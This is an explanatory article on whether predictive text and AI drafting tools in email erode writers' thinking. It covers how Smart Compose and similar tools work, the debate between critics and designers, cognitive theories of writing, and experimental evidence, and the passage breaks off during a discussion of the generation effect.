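# Does predictive text in email erode the thinking that goes into writing?

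## What email writing tools suggest, and what the dispute is about

Predictive text software guesses the next words from what a person has typed and offers them as suggestions. It began in typing aids and on phones, and email programs have expanded it over the past decade. Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook now complete sentences, suggest ready-made replies and write whole emails from a one-line instruction.

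People disagree about what writers lose by using this help. Critics say that composing a message forces a person to think about what it should say, and that they no longer have to when software supplies the words. Defenders reply that the software takes over stock phrases, which nobody had to think about anyway. In this context, writing "by hand" means producing every word unaided, so an email typed entirely by the sender counts. Whether writing with a pen helps the mind in ways that typing does not is a separate question.

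### Next words and phrases

The simplest tools suggest one word at a time. On a phone, a bar above the keyboard shows a few candidates for the next word, and a tap inserts one. Higgs, McCallum and colleagues (2021), in *RE-AIMing Predictive Text*, traced this bar back to communication aids for novice and reluctant typists. T9, a related but older tool on keypad phones, worked out a word from an ambiguous run of digits; Quartz gives the example of 8-4-3, which usually meant "the". T9 users already had the word in mind, whereas QuickType, which Apple added to the iPhone in 2014, offered words that the writer had not begun to type. The philosopher Selinger (2015), in *Will autocomplete make you too predictable?*, imagined a friend asking whether to have dinner at 5 or 6, and the phone offering "5", "6" and "not sure".

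Phrase suggestions run from a few words up to a sentence. Gmail's Smart Compose, which Google launched in May 2018, shows them in gray at the cursor, inside the text the user is writing (an inline suggestion), and the user presses Tab to insert them. Smart Compose uses a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) described how they built it from about 8 billion English emails. The model uses the words typed so far, the subject line, the previous email in the exchange, the date and time, and the user's locale, so it can propose "Happy Thanksgiving" in the right month. The system makes a new prediction at almost every keystroke, and the engineers required it to respond within 60 milliseconds at least 90% of the time.

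Suppose someone wants to write, "I think we should delay the launch, but please let me know if you have any questions." Many verbs could follow "I think we should". To use illustrative probabilities, the model might give "meet" 0.10, "go" 0.08 and "delay", the word the writer has in mind, 0.01. The system keeps the few most probable candidates, extends each with its most likely next words, drops the least probable and repeats until the candidates reach the end of a sentence or a maximum length. Engineers call this procedure beam search.

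Each finished candidate then receives a confidence score, which is the logarithm of its probability, adjusted for length. Without the adjustment every extra word would count against a phrase, because multiplying probabilities makes the product smaller. In its simplest form, for a continuation of n words, the score is

(1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word n)],

where each p is the probability of that word given everything before it. A score of 0 would mean certainty, and lower scores mean more doubt. The system displays only the best candidate, and only if its score clears a threshold. Suppose the threshold is −0.5:

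| Typed so far | Best continuation, with the probability of each word | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I think we should | meet (0.10) next (0.15) week (0.60) | −1.57 | No |
| … but please let me | know (0.90) if (0.70) you (0.85) have (0.75) any (0.90) questions (0.88) | −0.19 | Yes |

The tool supplies the courtesy at the end but gives the writer no help with the decision about the launch. The defenders' argument therefore has some technical basis, because the threshold favours phrases that a great many people would write at the same point.

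Google's engineers set the confidence threshold to meet a target for how often suggestions should appear. How much of a message the suggestions cover is therefore a product decision, and the threshold does not single out phrases that need no thought. A model's confidence in a phrase also does not show that the writer meant it. Chen and colleagues compared their models' suggestions with what people had written. One-word suggestions matched about 85 percent of the time, but five-word suggestions matched exactly in only 32 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the model. Many of the misses were presumably harmless rewordings, but the measure does not distinguish those from changes of meaning.

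Smart Compose also learns from the individual. A second, much smaller model, trained on the user's own sent mail, contributes to each prediction:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global).

Blending the general model with a personal model brought predictions closest to real emails when the personal model had a weight of 0.4. In one test account, the general model completed "Will this work for sm" with "all group", while the blended model completed it with "artcompose?" to form the project's name, "smartcompose". Suggestions like this supply part of an email's content as well as its phrasing.

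### Replies and whole drafts

A reply suggestion is a complete short answer to a received message, which the user can send or edit with a tap. Google announced the first version, Smart Reply, in November 2015, presenting it as a way to make answering email on a phone easier. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, had found that about a quarter of replies contained no more than 20 words or punctuation marks. Their system first estimates whether the recipient of a message is likely to reply on a phone. This step screens out promotional mail, as well as messages whose open-ended questions or sensitive topics make a short reply inappropriate. About 11 percent of messages passed this step.

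For suggested replies, a neural network scores possible answers from a fixed stock. The engineers built this stock from frequent, anonymised sentences, grouped them by meaning and had people check the groups. The system then picks three answers, skipping any that means the same as a higher-scoring one. An early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to nearly everything, as Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) recounts, because the phrase is so common in email that it was a safe guess. The network also heavily favoured agreement, so the engineers added a rule that if the top answers include a yes but no refusal, a refusal takes third place. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" the system offered "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

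The user still decides between yes and no, but chooses from a short list of suggested replies. In *The Next Word*, an essay for *The New Yorker*, the journalist Seabrook (2019) admitted to answering his editor's detailed comments with "Got it!" He had not really understood them, but there was no suggested reply for saying so.

Drafting tools write the most. With Gmail's Help me write, the user describes the message in a sentence or two and a large language model writes the full text. The user can then have it rewritten with the Formalize, Elaborate and Shorten buttons (9to5Google, *Gmail making Help Me Write, AI summaries, & Suggested Replies free*, 2026). On a phone, the draft opens in a separate panel and enters the email only when the user taps "Insert" (Gangwar, *Google is working on a simpler, faster way*, 2026). *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites an earlier comparison by Fu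 and colleagues, in which suggestions of whole emails turned people into editors and helped them finish faster, while sentence suggestions left them with a greater sense of agency and more original content.

How much a person has to work out before using a drafting tool depends on the instruction they give it. The instruction can include the facts, the reasons and the tone, or it can name only the occasion and leave the content to the model, as in Google's example, "Draft a professional follow-up and thank-you for the interview". Gmail's newer reply suggestions need no instruction. According to Google's help pages, they pull details such as flight times from the user's other emails and imitate the user's tone. This makes it hard to maintain the old distinction between a three-word reply and a full draft.

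### What Gmail and Outlook offer in late 2026

Gmail and Outlook both still suggest phrases. Gmail's Smart Compose works in five languages, and Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* states that the suggestions and their adaptation to the user's style are both on by default. Outlook shows similar predictions in gray, which the user accepts with Tab or the right arrow key, according to HWS's *Enabling or Disabling Text Predictions in Outlook Webmail*.

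The larger change of 2026 was the spread of tools that draft emails. In January, Google began giving free personal accounts Help me write and the newer Suggested Replies, starting in the United States (*Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). In May, Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* still listed free accounts as eligible only in the United States, while paying subscribers and certain business plans had Help me write worldwide in eight languages. On 10 November, Google (2026) extended a non-personalised version of Help me write to all users aged 18 and over of Workspace, its package of email and office software for companies, schools and other organisations. Unlike the personalised version, it cannot draw on a user's files and earlier emails. It is on by default for users who have enabled Gmail's "smart features", but users can switch it off and administrators can disable it.

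Microsoft has moved in the same direction, and in March 2026 it started to roll out an Outlook design in which its assistant, Copilot, works in a chat window beside the message. In its notice, *Collaborate with Copilot in Outlook while drafting email*, Microsoft promises that users will get from a blank message to a polished draft faster and stay in control of the final content. By July it had made side-by-side drafting the default for users with a Copilot licence. In the web version, clicking "Reply" also brings up complete drafts based on the conversation so far, as Chris Menard Training's *How to Use Copilot Smart Reply Suggestions in Outlook* shows.

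The effect of being "on by default" depends on the tool. Smart Compose suggests words mid-sentence without being asked, while Help me write adds a button that does nothing until the writer presses it and types an instruction. This difference may shrink, since Gangwar reported in October that unreleased code in the Gmail app puts a "Describe your message" box in every new email.

### The two claims

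Seabrook had spent several days refusing to press Tab to accept suggestions. If he let the algorithms finish his sentences, he asked, "how long would it be before the machine started thinking for me?" Then, in an email to his son, he typed "I am p", intending "pleased", and Smart Compose offered "proud of you". He accepted the suggestion, but was unsettled that "the machine was more thoughtful than I was".

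Both sides could cite this story. The phrase came from other people's emails and displaced what Seabrook had been about to say, which is just what critics object to. But he also noticed the suggestion, reflected that he does not say such a thing often enough, and agreed with it, so he did some thinking, though only after the words appeared.

Selinger argues the worry more fully. He wrote that predictive text works "by encouraging us not to think too deeply about our words", which makes communication less intentional. He had explained his reasoning shortly before QuickType appeared, in Big Think's *Why Your Devices Shouldn’t Do the Work of Being You*, an interview with the journalist David Berreby. He argued that people will tend to accept suggestions because they are usually good enough and overriding them takes effort. People then struggle less to find the right word, and Selinger thinks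 that struggle is what makes a message express something. The predictions also come from a person's past behaviour, so accepting them nudges that person towards being what he called "a facsimile of yourself". The writer Nicholas Carr took up the same point in Rough Type's *Speak, algorithm*, arguing that people who follow predictive algorithms become more predictable.

The designers describe something much more modest. In *SUBJECT*, the post that announced Smart Compose, Lambert (2018) wrote that it saves time by "cutting back on repetitive writing", and Chen and colleagues refer to "repetitive idiomatic writing". Lambert told Seabrook that the idea came partly from the shortcuts programmers use for long strings of identical code. Neither text says outright that such phrases take no thought, but the conclusion that nothing is lost depends on that premise. Berreby argued more directly to Selinger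 that if the prediction is good, the person would probably have written the same thing anyway, and that automating the repetitive parts of life leaves more time for the rest.

Selinger calls stock phrases efficient where nothing creative is needed. He disagrees with Berreby about what happens when the prediction is accurate. He argues that "effort is the currency of care," so a message that took its sender no effort is worth less to the recipient, even if every word is the same. This is a claim about relationships, and no measurement of the writer's thinking could confirm or refute it. Experiments can test the separate claim that suggestions displace thoughts the writer would otherwise have had.

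Chokshi (2021), in *Smart Compose*, calls Seabrook's question the epitome of a "techno-moral panic" and objects that the preoccupation with effects on the individual mind draws attention away from other questions about word prediction. Selinger's own essay includes a precedent for her suspicion, recalling that fears about texting shorthand ruining people's language came to nothing. But calling the worry a panic doesn't show that it is false. The designers' promise deserves the same scrutiny, since Higgs and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Quinn and Zhai in which reading and using suggestions on a phone slowed people down on average.

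Most of these arguments date from before tools that draft whole emails, and the defence has shifted since, because a complete email can't be described as repetitive phrasing. Google now recommends Help me write for "removing the friction of manual sorting and drafting", and Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, thinks a decent draft is plainly better than "staring at a blank compose window". Critics like Selinger think the friction is the valuable part. A defence of drafting tools therefore has to show either that the thinking happens elsewhere, in the instruction and the editing, or that most email doesn't need it.

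### Four meanings of "thinking"

"Thinking" is too broad a word to test, and the two sides often use it for different things. Studies can measure at least four.

Researchers use the term "idea generation" for working out what to say, such as deciding that a launch should be delayed and why. Models of the writing process separate this from transcription, which is typing words already chosen. A tool that only reduces typing might leave idea generation unchanged or even free some attention for it, while a tool that proposes the point of the message might replace it. To study these effects, researchers can count the points a text makes or record what a writer does in the seconds before and after a suggestion.

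Choosing words is easier to observe, because the finished text preserves the result. Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* reports that a group at Harvard found people wrote more succinctly with predictive text. A shorter text shows that the wording changed, but length alone doesn't show whether the text lost padding or an idea.

Forming a judgement matters because people often make up their minds about things like an offer or a colleague's plan while they write. Experimenters can ask writers for their opinions afterwards and compare the answers of those who had different suggestions or none. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) did this with a writing assistant modelled on Smart Compose.

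Whether people keep the skill matters for the emails they will write later. A study can measure this only by testing unaided performance, meaning how well people write after the tool is taken away. The critics differ on whether the skill fades. Seabrook says that he has stopped trying to spell, because the spell-checker can find the word from a rough attempt. Selinger, in most respects the harsher of the two, wrote that predictive texting "won't make our abilities atrophy". He expected people to keep the ability but feared that they would use it less.

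## Theories of how writing and thinking are linked

Psychologists have argued since about 1980 over how writing and thinking are connected, and their theories offer some support to both sides of the dispute about predictive text. Critics can cite accounts in which people work out their ideas by writing, while defenders can cite research on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. If typing and choosing words take up part of that capacity, a tool that handles them should leave more room for thought.

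### Writing as problem-solving

In 1980 and 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes published a model of writing with three processes: planning (generating ideas, organising them and setting goals), translating (putting the ideas into language) and reviewing (rereading and revising). Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, stress that writers don't go through these in fixed stages. They can plan, write half a sentence, reread it and change the plan. Goals guide the whole process, especially the effect the writer wants to have on the reader. Flower and Hayes thought writers discover new ideas by setting themselves goals like these and working out how to meet them.

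In 2012, Hayes revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, removing planning and reviewing as separate processes and adding working memory, transcription and motivation. The revised model has a "proposer" that produces ideas, a "translator" that turns them into language, a "transcriber" that gets the language onto the page and an "evaluator" that checks the output of the other three. In these terms, a phrase suggestion does the work of the translator and transcriber, and also that of the proposer if the writer doesn't already have an idea.

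Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia asked why children write passable essays while showing almost none of the planning that experts do. Their answer, explained in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition* (Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia, 1988), is that there are two ways to produce a text. In one, "knowledge telling", the writer takes a cue from the topic or the type of text, thinks of something to say, checks that it fits and writes it down, then uses that sentence as the next cue. The result can be orderly because the writer's memory is already organised and the type of text has a familiar shape. *From Novice to Expert* (McCutchen, 2011) gives the example of a seven-year-old girl writing about swimming, who remarked, "All my sentences start with my, so I should just put it there," and wrote "My" at the start of the next three lines.

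In "knowledge transforming", the writer moves between working out what is true or what to believe and working out how to get it across. Someone who wants to strengthen an argument may look for an example, fail to find a good one and revise the belief itself. Bereiter and colleagues used the essay question "Should children be able to choose the subjects they study in school?" A writer can answer with a plain "no" just by telling what she already knows. The researchers would expect a point like "The degree of choice should increase with age" from a writer who had reworked what she knew.

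They also assumed that experts can write in either way and choose the one that suits the task. Competent adults therefore don't need to rework anything to answer a routine email, so a tool that completes the email doesn't interrupt any reworking.

### Finding ideas while drafting

David Galbraith objects that these models treat ideas as ready-made items that writers retrieve from memory and then arrange. In his account, most of what a person knows about a topic lies instead in the strengths of the connections within a network, built up over a lifetime. The person finds out what they think only by producing sentences.

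The process runs in a cycle. The topic activates the network, which settles into the best-fitting pattern, and the writer puts this pattern into words. One sentence can capture only part of it. The sentence then feeds back into the network and damps the part already expressed, so the next cycle produces something different, perhaps a qualification or even a contradiction. Galbraith and Baaijen illustrate this with an invented student explaining why a balance beam tips. The student writes that a greater weight on one side tips it, adds "if the weight is placed at the same location", sees that position matters and ends by wondering whether the answer depends on both weight and distance.

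Galbraith argues that writers learn something by writing only if two conditions hold. Their own understanding has to guide several sentences in a row, without a fixed plan imposed from outside, and they have to express ideas they had not already made explicit to themselves.

A second, deliberate process reorganises the material for the reader, and it can get in the way of the first. Galbraith and Baaijen describe a participant writing about dependence on the internet. She listed good and bad effects, asked herself whether internet use should be banned, answered no, remembered an alcohol industry slogan about moderation and arrived at "enjoy the internet but in moderation". She made this her title, then deleted the paragraphs that had led her to it and wrote a short conclusion.

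The finished text therefore showed little of how she had reached her view. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, identify a broader difference between the theories. If discovery comes from solving problems about how to address the reader, the effort that improves a text should also improve the writer's understanding. But if it comes partly from spontaneous drafting, a text can improve without its writer understanding more, so a more polished email would be poor evidence that its sender had thought harder.

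### The limits of working memory

The defenders' best theoretical argument starts from the number of things a writer has to do at once. *Working Memory in Written Composition* (Kellogg, Whiteford and colleagues, 2013) reviews the research on a model that Ronald Kellogg proposed in 1996. He combined Flower and Hayes's processes with a standard account of working memory, which has a "central executive" that directs attention and two temporary stores, one for the sounds of words and one for images. Planning, wording, reading and editing all draw heavily on the central executive. Wording and reading also use the store for sounds, where a writer can try out a sentence silently before typing it. Because attention is limited, whatever one process uses is unavailable to the others.

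Virginia Berninger and her colleagues built a similar idea into their "simple view of writing", in which transcription, text generation and self-management (including planning and reviewing) compete for working memory. The Education Endowment Foundation's *How ‘The Simple View of Writing’ can help you develop your pupils’ fluency in writing* describes Jamie, a pupil who speaks well but writes slowly and struggles with spelling. Getting words down and spelling them takes so much of his attention that he has less left for extending his ideas.

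McCutchen argues that fluency relieves this pressure, and suggests that children may resort to knowledge telling because it is all they have the capacity for. Kellogg (2008) likewise holds in *Training Writing Skills* that writers can rework their ideas only when they have enough executive attention free. It seems to follow that a tool that takes over the mechanical parts of writing should make deeper thinking possible.

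But these researchers were explaining what happens when people become fluent through practice. Software that supplies the words is a different case, for two reasons. The first is that practised adults have little to gain from typing less. In Kellogg's model, skilled typing makes almost no demand on the central executive, so the main saving would have to come from wording. The second is that a suggestion creates work of its own, since the writer has to read it and decide whether it says what she means. Reading and editing are both among the demanding processes. Roughly,

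attention freed = attention saved on wording and typing − attention spent on reading and judging the suggestion.

Predictive text can have a negative effect on thinking if it removes more thought than it frees for other things. Someone who has typed "please let me know if you have any questions" a thousand times hardly needs to think about it. If stock phrases take so little thought, a tool that supplies them saves time but frees very little thought. It would free much more by supplying phrases that are hard to word, but those are also the phrases for which the claim that nothing is lost is weakest.

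### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that the task is less demanding. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Pressing Tab to accept a suggested phrase fits this definition, as does some ordinary writing, such as noting an appointment in a calendar instead of remembering it.

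Unlike a reminder, which preserves a decision someone has already made, a phrase suggestion can supply the decision itself. The theories above imply that offloading work to a tool should help when only the result of the work matters and the person has a use for the attention saved. It should do harm when doing the work would also have given the person something else they needed, such as a clearer view of a problem.

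People may not be able to tell these cases apart. According to Technology Networks' summary of Risko and Gilbert's review, people offload mental work when they believe it is more efficient than relying on their own abilities, and that belief can be mistaken. A writer who accepts a suggestion can notice the seconds it saves, but she can't notice an idea she would otherwise have had a sentence later.

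### Two emails

Suppose Maria has two messages to answer. In the first, someone asks whether she can meet on Thursday at three. She looks at her calendar and writes, "Thursday at 3 works for me. See you then."

The second comes from Tom, a colleague, who wants her to present his team's survey results to a client on Monday. She doesn't want to, but hasn't worked out why. Writing unaided, she begins, "I'm afraid I can't present the results on Monday because I have too much on this week." She rereads this and sees that Tom could move the meeting. The reason she gave isn't quite true either. Her real objection is that she had no part in the survey and couldn't answer questions about how the team ran it. After writing that down, she realises that she could present the budget if Tom came along to cover the survey.

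Each theory can explain what happened. For Flower and Hayes, and for Bereiter and colleagues, Maria's problem of how to refuse her reader without inviting a second request became a problem of what her objection really was. For Galbraith, her first excuse expressed only part of what she knew, and seeing it on the screen brought out the rest. On the limited-capacity view, she had to find the reason while composing a tactful sentence, and the two tasks competed.

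The table shows the predictions for when phrase suggestions appear as Maria types. It has separate entries for the refusal, depending on whether she has decided on her reason beforehand.

| Theory | Confirming the appointment | Refusing, reason already settled | Refusing, reason not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing as problem-solving | No loss | Little loss, if she still checks the wording against her aims | Loss if she takes the phrase and stops looking for a reason |
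| Finding ideas while drafting | No loss | Little loss | Loss, because her own sentences would have led her to the reason |
| Limited capacity | A few seconds saved | More attention for tone and errors | More attention for finding the reason, less whatever the suggestion costs to read |

The theories agree about the appointment email. Maria knew the answer before she started typing, so typing it could not give her any new understanding. The theories also largely agree about a refusal whose reason she has already settled. In that case, help with the phrasing may let her think about how Tom will take it.

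The two theories conflict in the last column. While Maria is still looking for her reason, composing a sentence makes the search harder according to the limited-capacity theory, whereas Galbraith holds that composing the sentence is the search. If a suggestion supplies the wording, the first theory predicts that she will think better and the second that she will think less.

The type of message matters mainly because it affects how much the writer knows about what to say when the suggestion appears. Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, added a "working memory state" to Hayes's model to represent what the writer has in mind when a suggestion arrives. The idea and its wording may each be partial or complete. Someone writing a refusal can pass through several of these states within one sentence. Maria, for example, may be certain of "I'm afraid I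 can't" but have nothing to put after "because".

Smart Compose's confidence threshold should stop it from suggesting most reasons for her to decline, but it might still suggest a common excuse such as "I have a prior commitment". If she tells a drafting tool to "politely decline", the model would choose the reason. But if she writes "decline because I can't answer questions about the survey, but offer to do the budget", she does the thinking that the theories are concerned with while writing the instruction.

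### Can a writer hand over the words and keep the ideas?

Defenders of predictive text assume that people work out what they want to say before they choose the words. Kellogg's model gives this assumption some support, because in the model a person needs something to say before she can word it. Kellogg and colleagues also cite studies of brain-injured patients which indicate that people store a word's meaning separately from its sound.

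But the idea comes before the words only for one small piece of text at a time. In the account of speech that Kellogg and colleagues draw on, people start to word one phrase while they are still working out the next. If writers do the same, Maria may know what she means only up to the end of a clause, and a suggestion of five or six words can extend beyond it.

Berninger's work does not separate content from wording either. She and Lee Swanson distinguished transcription from text generation, which, as McCutchen describes it, includes selecting content, choosing words and building sentences. A spell-checker helps with transcription, but a phrase suggestion falls under text generation.

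McCutchen's record of a newspaper wine columnist thinking aloud shows how closely writing and thinking can be linked. The columnist wrote "This is the grape used in the hardest", then asked himself why cabernet sauvignon makes a wine last. He worried about being too technical for his readers, went back to "This is the grape that", and finished with "provides backbone to the wines of Bordeaux". By searching for a suitable phrase, he turned a remark about where the grape is used into an explanation of what it does. A program that accurately completed his first version would have left him with the remark, which was the weaker point.

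The critics' argument has a gap in the same place, because the columnist's case shows that looking for words can change what a person says, but not that the person has to produce every candidate wording. If discovery comes from solving problems, Maria could read "I have a prior commitment", notice that it's false and ask herself what her real objection is. Even Galbraith's theory leaves room for this, since in his cycle a sentence on the page provokes a response, and he does not establish that the sentence has to be the writer's own. Galbraith and Baaijen mention an earlier study, whose evidence they call circumstantial, in which science students wrote an explanation and immediately rejected it.

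To argue that suggestions erode thinking, critics also need to claim either that people are less likely to question a suggested phrase than one they wrote themselves, or that the phrase diverts them before they have formed their own idea. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) report in *Reactive Writers* that writers often turn to a suggestion before they have finished working out their own ideas, a way of composing they call reactive writing.

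### Where the freed attention goes

The limited-capacity theory explains why relief from one process frees attention for the others, but writers may not use that attention for their ideas. In *Competition for Working Memory among Writing Processes* (2001), Kellogg had college students write by hand or on a word processor and report, whenever a tone sounded, whether they were planning, wording or reviewing. Faster reactions to the tone indicated more spare capacity. Kellogg presumed that writing by hand left more capacity free because it was the more practised skill, and reviewing gained more from this than planning did. Maria might therefore use the attention she saves to catch a clumsy phrase, and still send the first excuse that came to mind. However, the study compared handwriting with typing, and relief from wording might have a different effect.

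Dictation provides another comparison, since it removes handwriting and spelling. McCutchen reports that dictation improved the texts of children in their first two years of school. But Bereiter and Scardamalia found that children who dictated produced longer texts than children who wrote, of about the same quality. After the experimenters encouraged the children to write more, their written texts became better than the dictated ones, so their main problem had been stopping too soon.

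McCutchen cites an experiment that made transcription harder for adults by having them write in unfamiliar joined-up capitals. Their sentences became shorter and their texts worse, which supports the idea of a shared limit. But Maria types fluently, so making transcription easier cannot help her as much as it helps a child who struggles to spell.

How writers use spare attention also depends on what they are trying to achieve. Bereiter and colleagues note that expert writers, given the same assignment as novices, make it harder by setting themselves stricter requirements. Many people, by contrast, just want to get through their email. A suggestion that supplies the courtesies may give Maria a little more time to find an honest answer for Tom if she cares about giving him one, but if she wants to clear her inbox before lunch, she'll probably spend that time on the next message.

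## Experiments on unaided writing and on offloading to tools

Psychologists and education researchers tested parts of this dispute long before email programs began to finish sentences. Some gave pupils extra writing and checked whether they learned more. Others slowed people's typing, compared how well people remembered words they had produced with how well they remembered words they had read, or let people look things up on a screen instead of remembering them. None of these experiments used email, and many ended with a test, which people almost never face after writing an email. The experiments can still help show whether producing one's own words makes a person think, as the critics assume.

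### Writing to learn

Many teachers believe that pupils understand a subject better if they write about it. In the 1970s this belief rested more on conviction than on evidence. *Trends in Research on Writing as a Learning Activity* (Klein and Boscolo, 2016) describes the influence of James Britton, who held, as Galbraith did later, that people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end, and that finishing it gives shape to what they know. Britton's large project in British schools recorded only what kinds of writing pupils did. Ackerman reviewed the experiments in 1993 and found that essay writing had produced more learning than other activities in only half of them.

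Researchers have since pooled the experiments in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement*, combined 48 programmes. Each compared students whose course put extra emphasis on writing with students who had conventional lessons, as Viechtbauer explains in *Studies on the Effectiveness of Writing-to-Learn Interventions*, and measured the difference with a grade, an exam or a quiz. To compare results from different tests, researchers convert them into an effect size:

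effect size = (average score of the writers − average score of the others) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread around the average. The 48 programmes had an average effect of about 0.22, which is small.

*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) had stricter criteria for including studies. It excluded any in which the two groups had different amounts of teaching time or covered different material, so the pupils who wrote had not simply studied for longer. The 56 experiments it included, with 6,235 pupils, had an average effect on learning of 0.30, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 0.41.

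An effect of 0.30 means that about 62 of every 100 pupils who wrote would score above the average of the pupils who didn't, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review for teachers. If writing made no difference, the number would be 50. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pupil who wrote would outscore a randomly chosen pupil who didn't about 58 times in 100. A gain of this size would be worthwhile across a school, but a teacher could easily miss it in any one pupil.

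The results also varied a lot around the average. According to The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for writing during math class*, the pupils who wrote learned less than the others in 18 percent of the studies, and Graham and colleagues could not work out why. They compared many kinds of assignment, test and study. The table gives four of these comparisons, from Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023).

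| What differed between the studies | Average effect (number of studies) | Average effect (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to reflect on one's own understanding | With prompts: 0.40 (30) | Without: 0.15 (25) |
| Purpose of the writing | Analysing and interpreting: 0.36 (38) | Recording information: 0.18 (17) |
| What the test measured | Applying knowledge: 0.45 (17) | Knowledge itself: 0.24 (7) |
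| Design of the study | True experiment: 0.21 (31) | Quasi-experiment: 0.42 (25) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are hints at most. The difference for prompts deserves more trust than the others because Bangert-Drowns and colleagues had also found larger effects where teachers prompted students to reflect. The last row is a reason for caution about the size of the benefit, since the average effect in true experiments was half that in the other studies. True experiments are the better test because chance decides who writes.

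Klein and Boscolo conclude that whether writing produces learning depends on the writer's goals and strategies. This is a weaker claim than critics of predictive text need. It also fits Bereiter and Scardamalia's distinction between telling what one knows and reworking it, since a pupil can fill a page by doing either.

Another problem with applying these results to predictive text is that the comparison groups mostly wrote less or not at all, and did other classwork instead. An experiment by Hand, Hohenshell and Prain, described by Clearing House Unterricht, comes a little closer because some of the comparison work was copying. All 73 pupils wrote an article explaining a biotechnology topic to younger students. Half the classes then wrote a newspaper article developing their ideas, while the others spent the same time on tasks such as worksheets or copying from the board. Eight weeks later,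 the pupils who had written the second article were ahead by 1.09 standard deviations. The experiment had only four classes, though, and its result was more than three times the average, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

Very little of this applies to an email confirming a meeting, because the writer has nothing to learn from it. Maria's refusal of Tom's request is more like the assignments that required analysis. The shortness of her email shouldn't matter, since Bangert-Drowns and colleagues found smaller effects from longer assignments. But the programmes that worked best ran over longer periods, and nobody prompts Maria to examine her reasons. In the studies without such prompts, the average effect was 0.15 and the margin of error included zero.

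### Typing more slowly

Some critics value unaided writing because it is slow. Medimorec and Risko, in *Effects of Disfluency in Writing*, had students type essays with one hand to test whether people can type too fast to write well. They chose one-handed typing because the students still knew where the keys were, so it should slow their typing without taking up much of their attention.

In the first experiment, 103 students had 50 minutes to write a 500-word narrative essay, about half of them one-handed. The one-handed typists averaged 298 milliseconds between keystrokes within a word, compared with 171 for the others. The researchers measured vocabulary with a text-analysis program. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.45 in the one-handed essays and 0.41 in the rest. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the researchers also used a measure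 that allows for length, and the one-handed essays scored higher on that too (84 against 78). They also contained rarer words. The one-handed typists found the task physically harder, but not significantly harder mentally.

A third experiment, in which 117 students wrote argumentative essays, gave much the same result. When the researchers combined the two experiments, the difference in word frequency was about half as large as the difference between narrative and argumentative essays.

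The effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, which used shorter texts. Each of 75 students wrote two 300-word essays, one with each method. The simple ratio was higher for the one-handed essays, but these were also shorter, and the measures that allow for length barely differed between the two methods. Medimorec and Risko suggest that the students didn't have time to get used to typing with one hand. Reports of more mental effort and frustration than in the first experiment are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers call it speculative.

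They and a colleague then tried a different handicap in *Disfluency effects on lexical selection* (2017). Students typed normally while the computer added a small delay between keystrokes, and their essays again had more varied and less common words. So the benefit seems to come from the extra time. Common words come to mind faster than rare ones, and typing more slowly gives the writer longer to think of the rare ones. At the speeds in the first experiment, the extra time on a five-letter word is less than two thirds of a second.

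The University of Waterloo, where Medimorec and Risko worked, publicised the experiments in *Slow down your typing to improve your writing, study says* (2016), claiming that people will probably write better if they type more slowly. The experiments do not establish that, because no reader judged the essays. Medimorec and Risko relied instead on earlier research in which human graders tended to prefer texts with richer vocabulary. They also cite the experiment with joined-up capitals, in which slowing people down made their texts worse. Of the four meanings of "thinking" in this dispute, these experiments measured only word choice, and a rarer word does not necessarily express a new idea.

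These findings do complicate the case for predictive text, which assumes that typing only takes up time and that any time saved is a gain. Practised typists chose different words merely because they were typing more slowly. A phrase suggestion changes the timing much more than one-handed typing does. If Maria accepts five words at once, she loses the short interval before each one in which another word might have occurred to her. She does spend time reading the suggestion, but she is considering the software's words during that time. This probably doesn't matter in a 50-word email, because the effect was hard to find even at 300 words and most people don't need a rarer word to agree to a meeting.

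Studies of handwriting often come up in this argument, but even a clear advantage for handwriting would not show that predictive text does harm, because people produce every word themselves with either a pen or a laptop. In 2014 Mueller and Oppenheimer reported that students who took lecture notes by hand learned more than students who used laptops, and suggested that typists copied the lecturer word for word while slower writers had to summarise. Urry and colleagues (2021), in *Don’t Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*, repeated their first experiment with 142 people. The laptop users again copied more of the lecturer's words, but the two groups did about equally well on the quiz, and eight similar studies showed the same pattern overall. Other researchers who repeated the work added a group that took no notes, and even that group did not score consistently worse.

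### Producing words and reading them

Memory research offers a more direct comparison. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) reported five experiments in which people either worked out a word from a clue or read it already written out. The clue consisted of a rule, a word and the first letter of the answer. In the example in Matuschak's notes on the paper, the rule "synonym", the word "rapid" and the letter "f" should lead to "fast".

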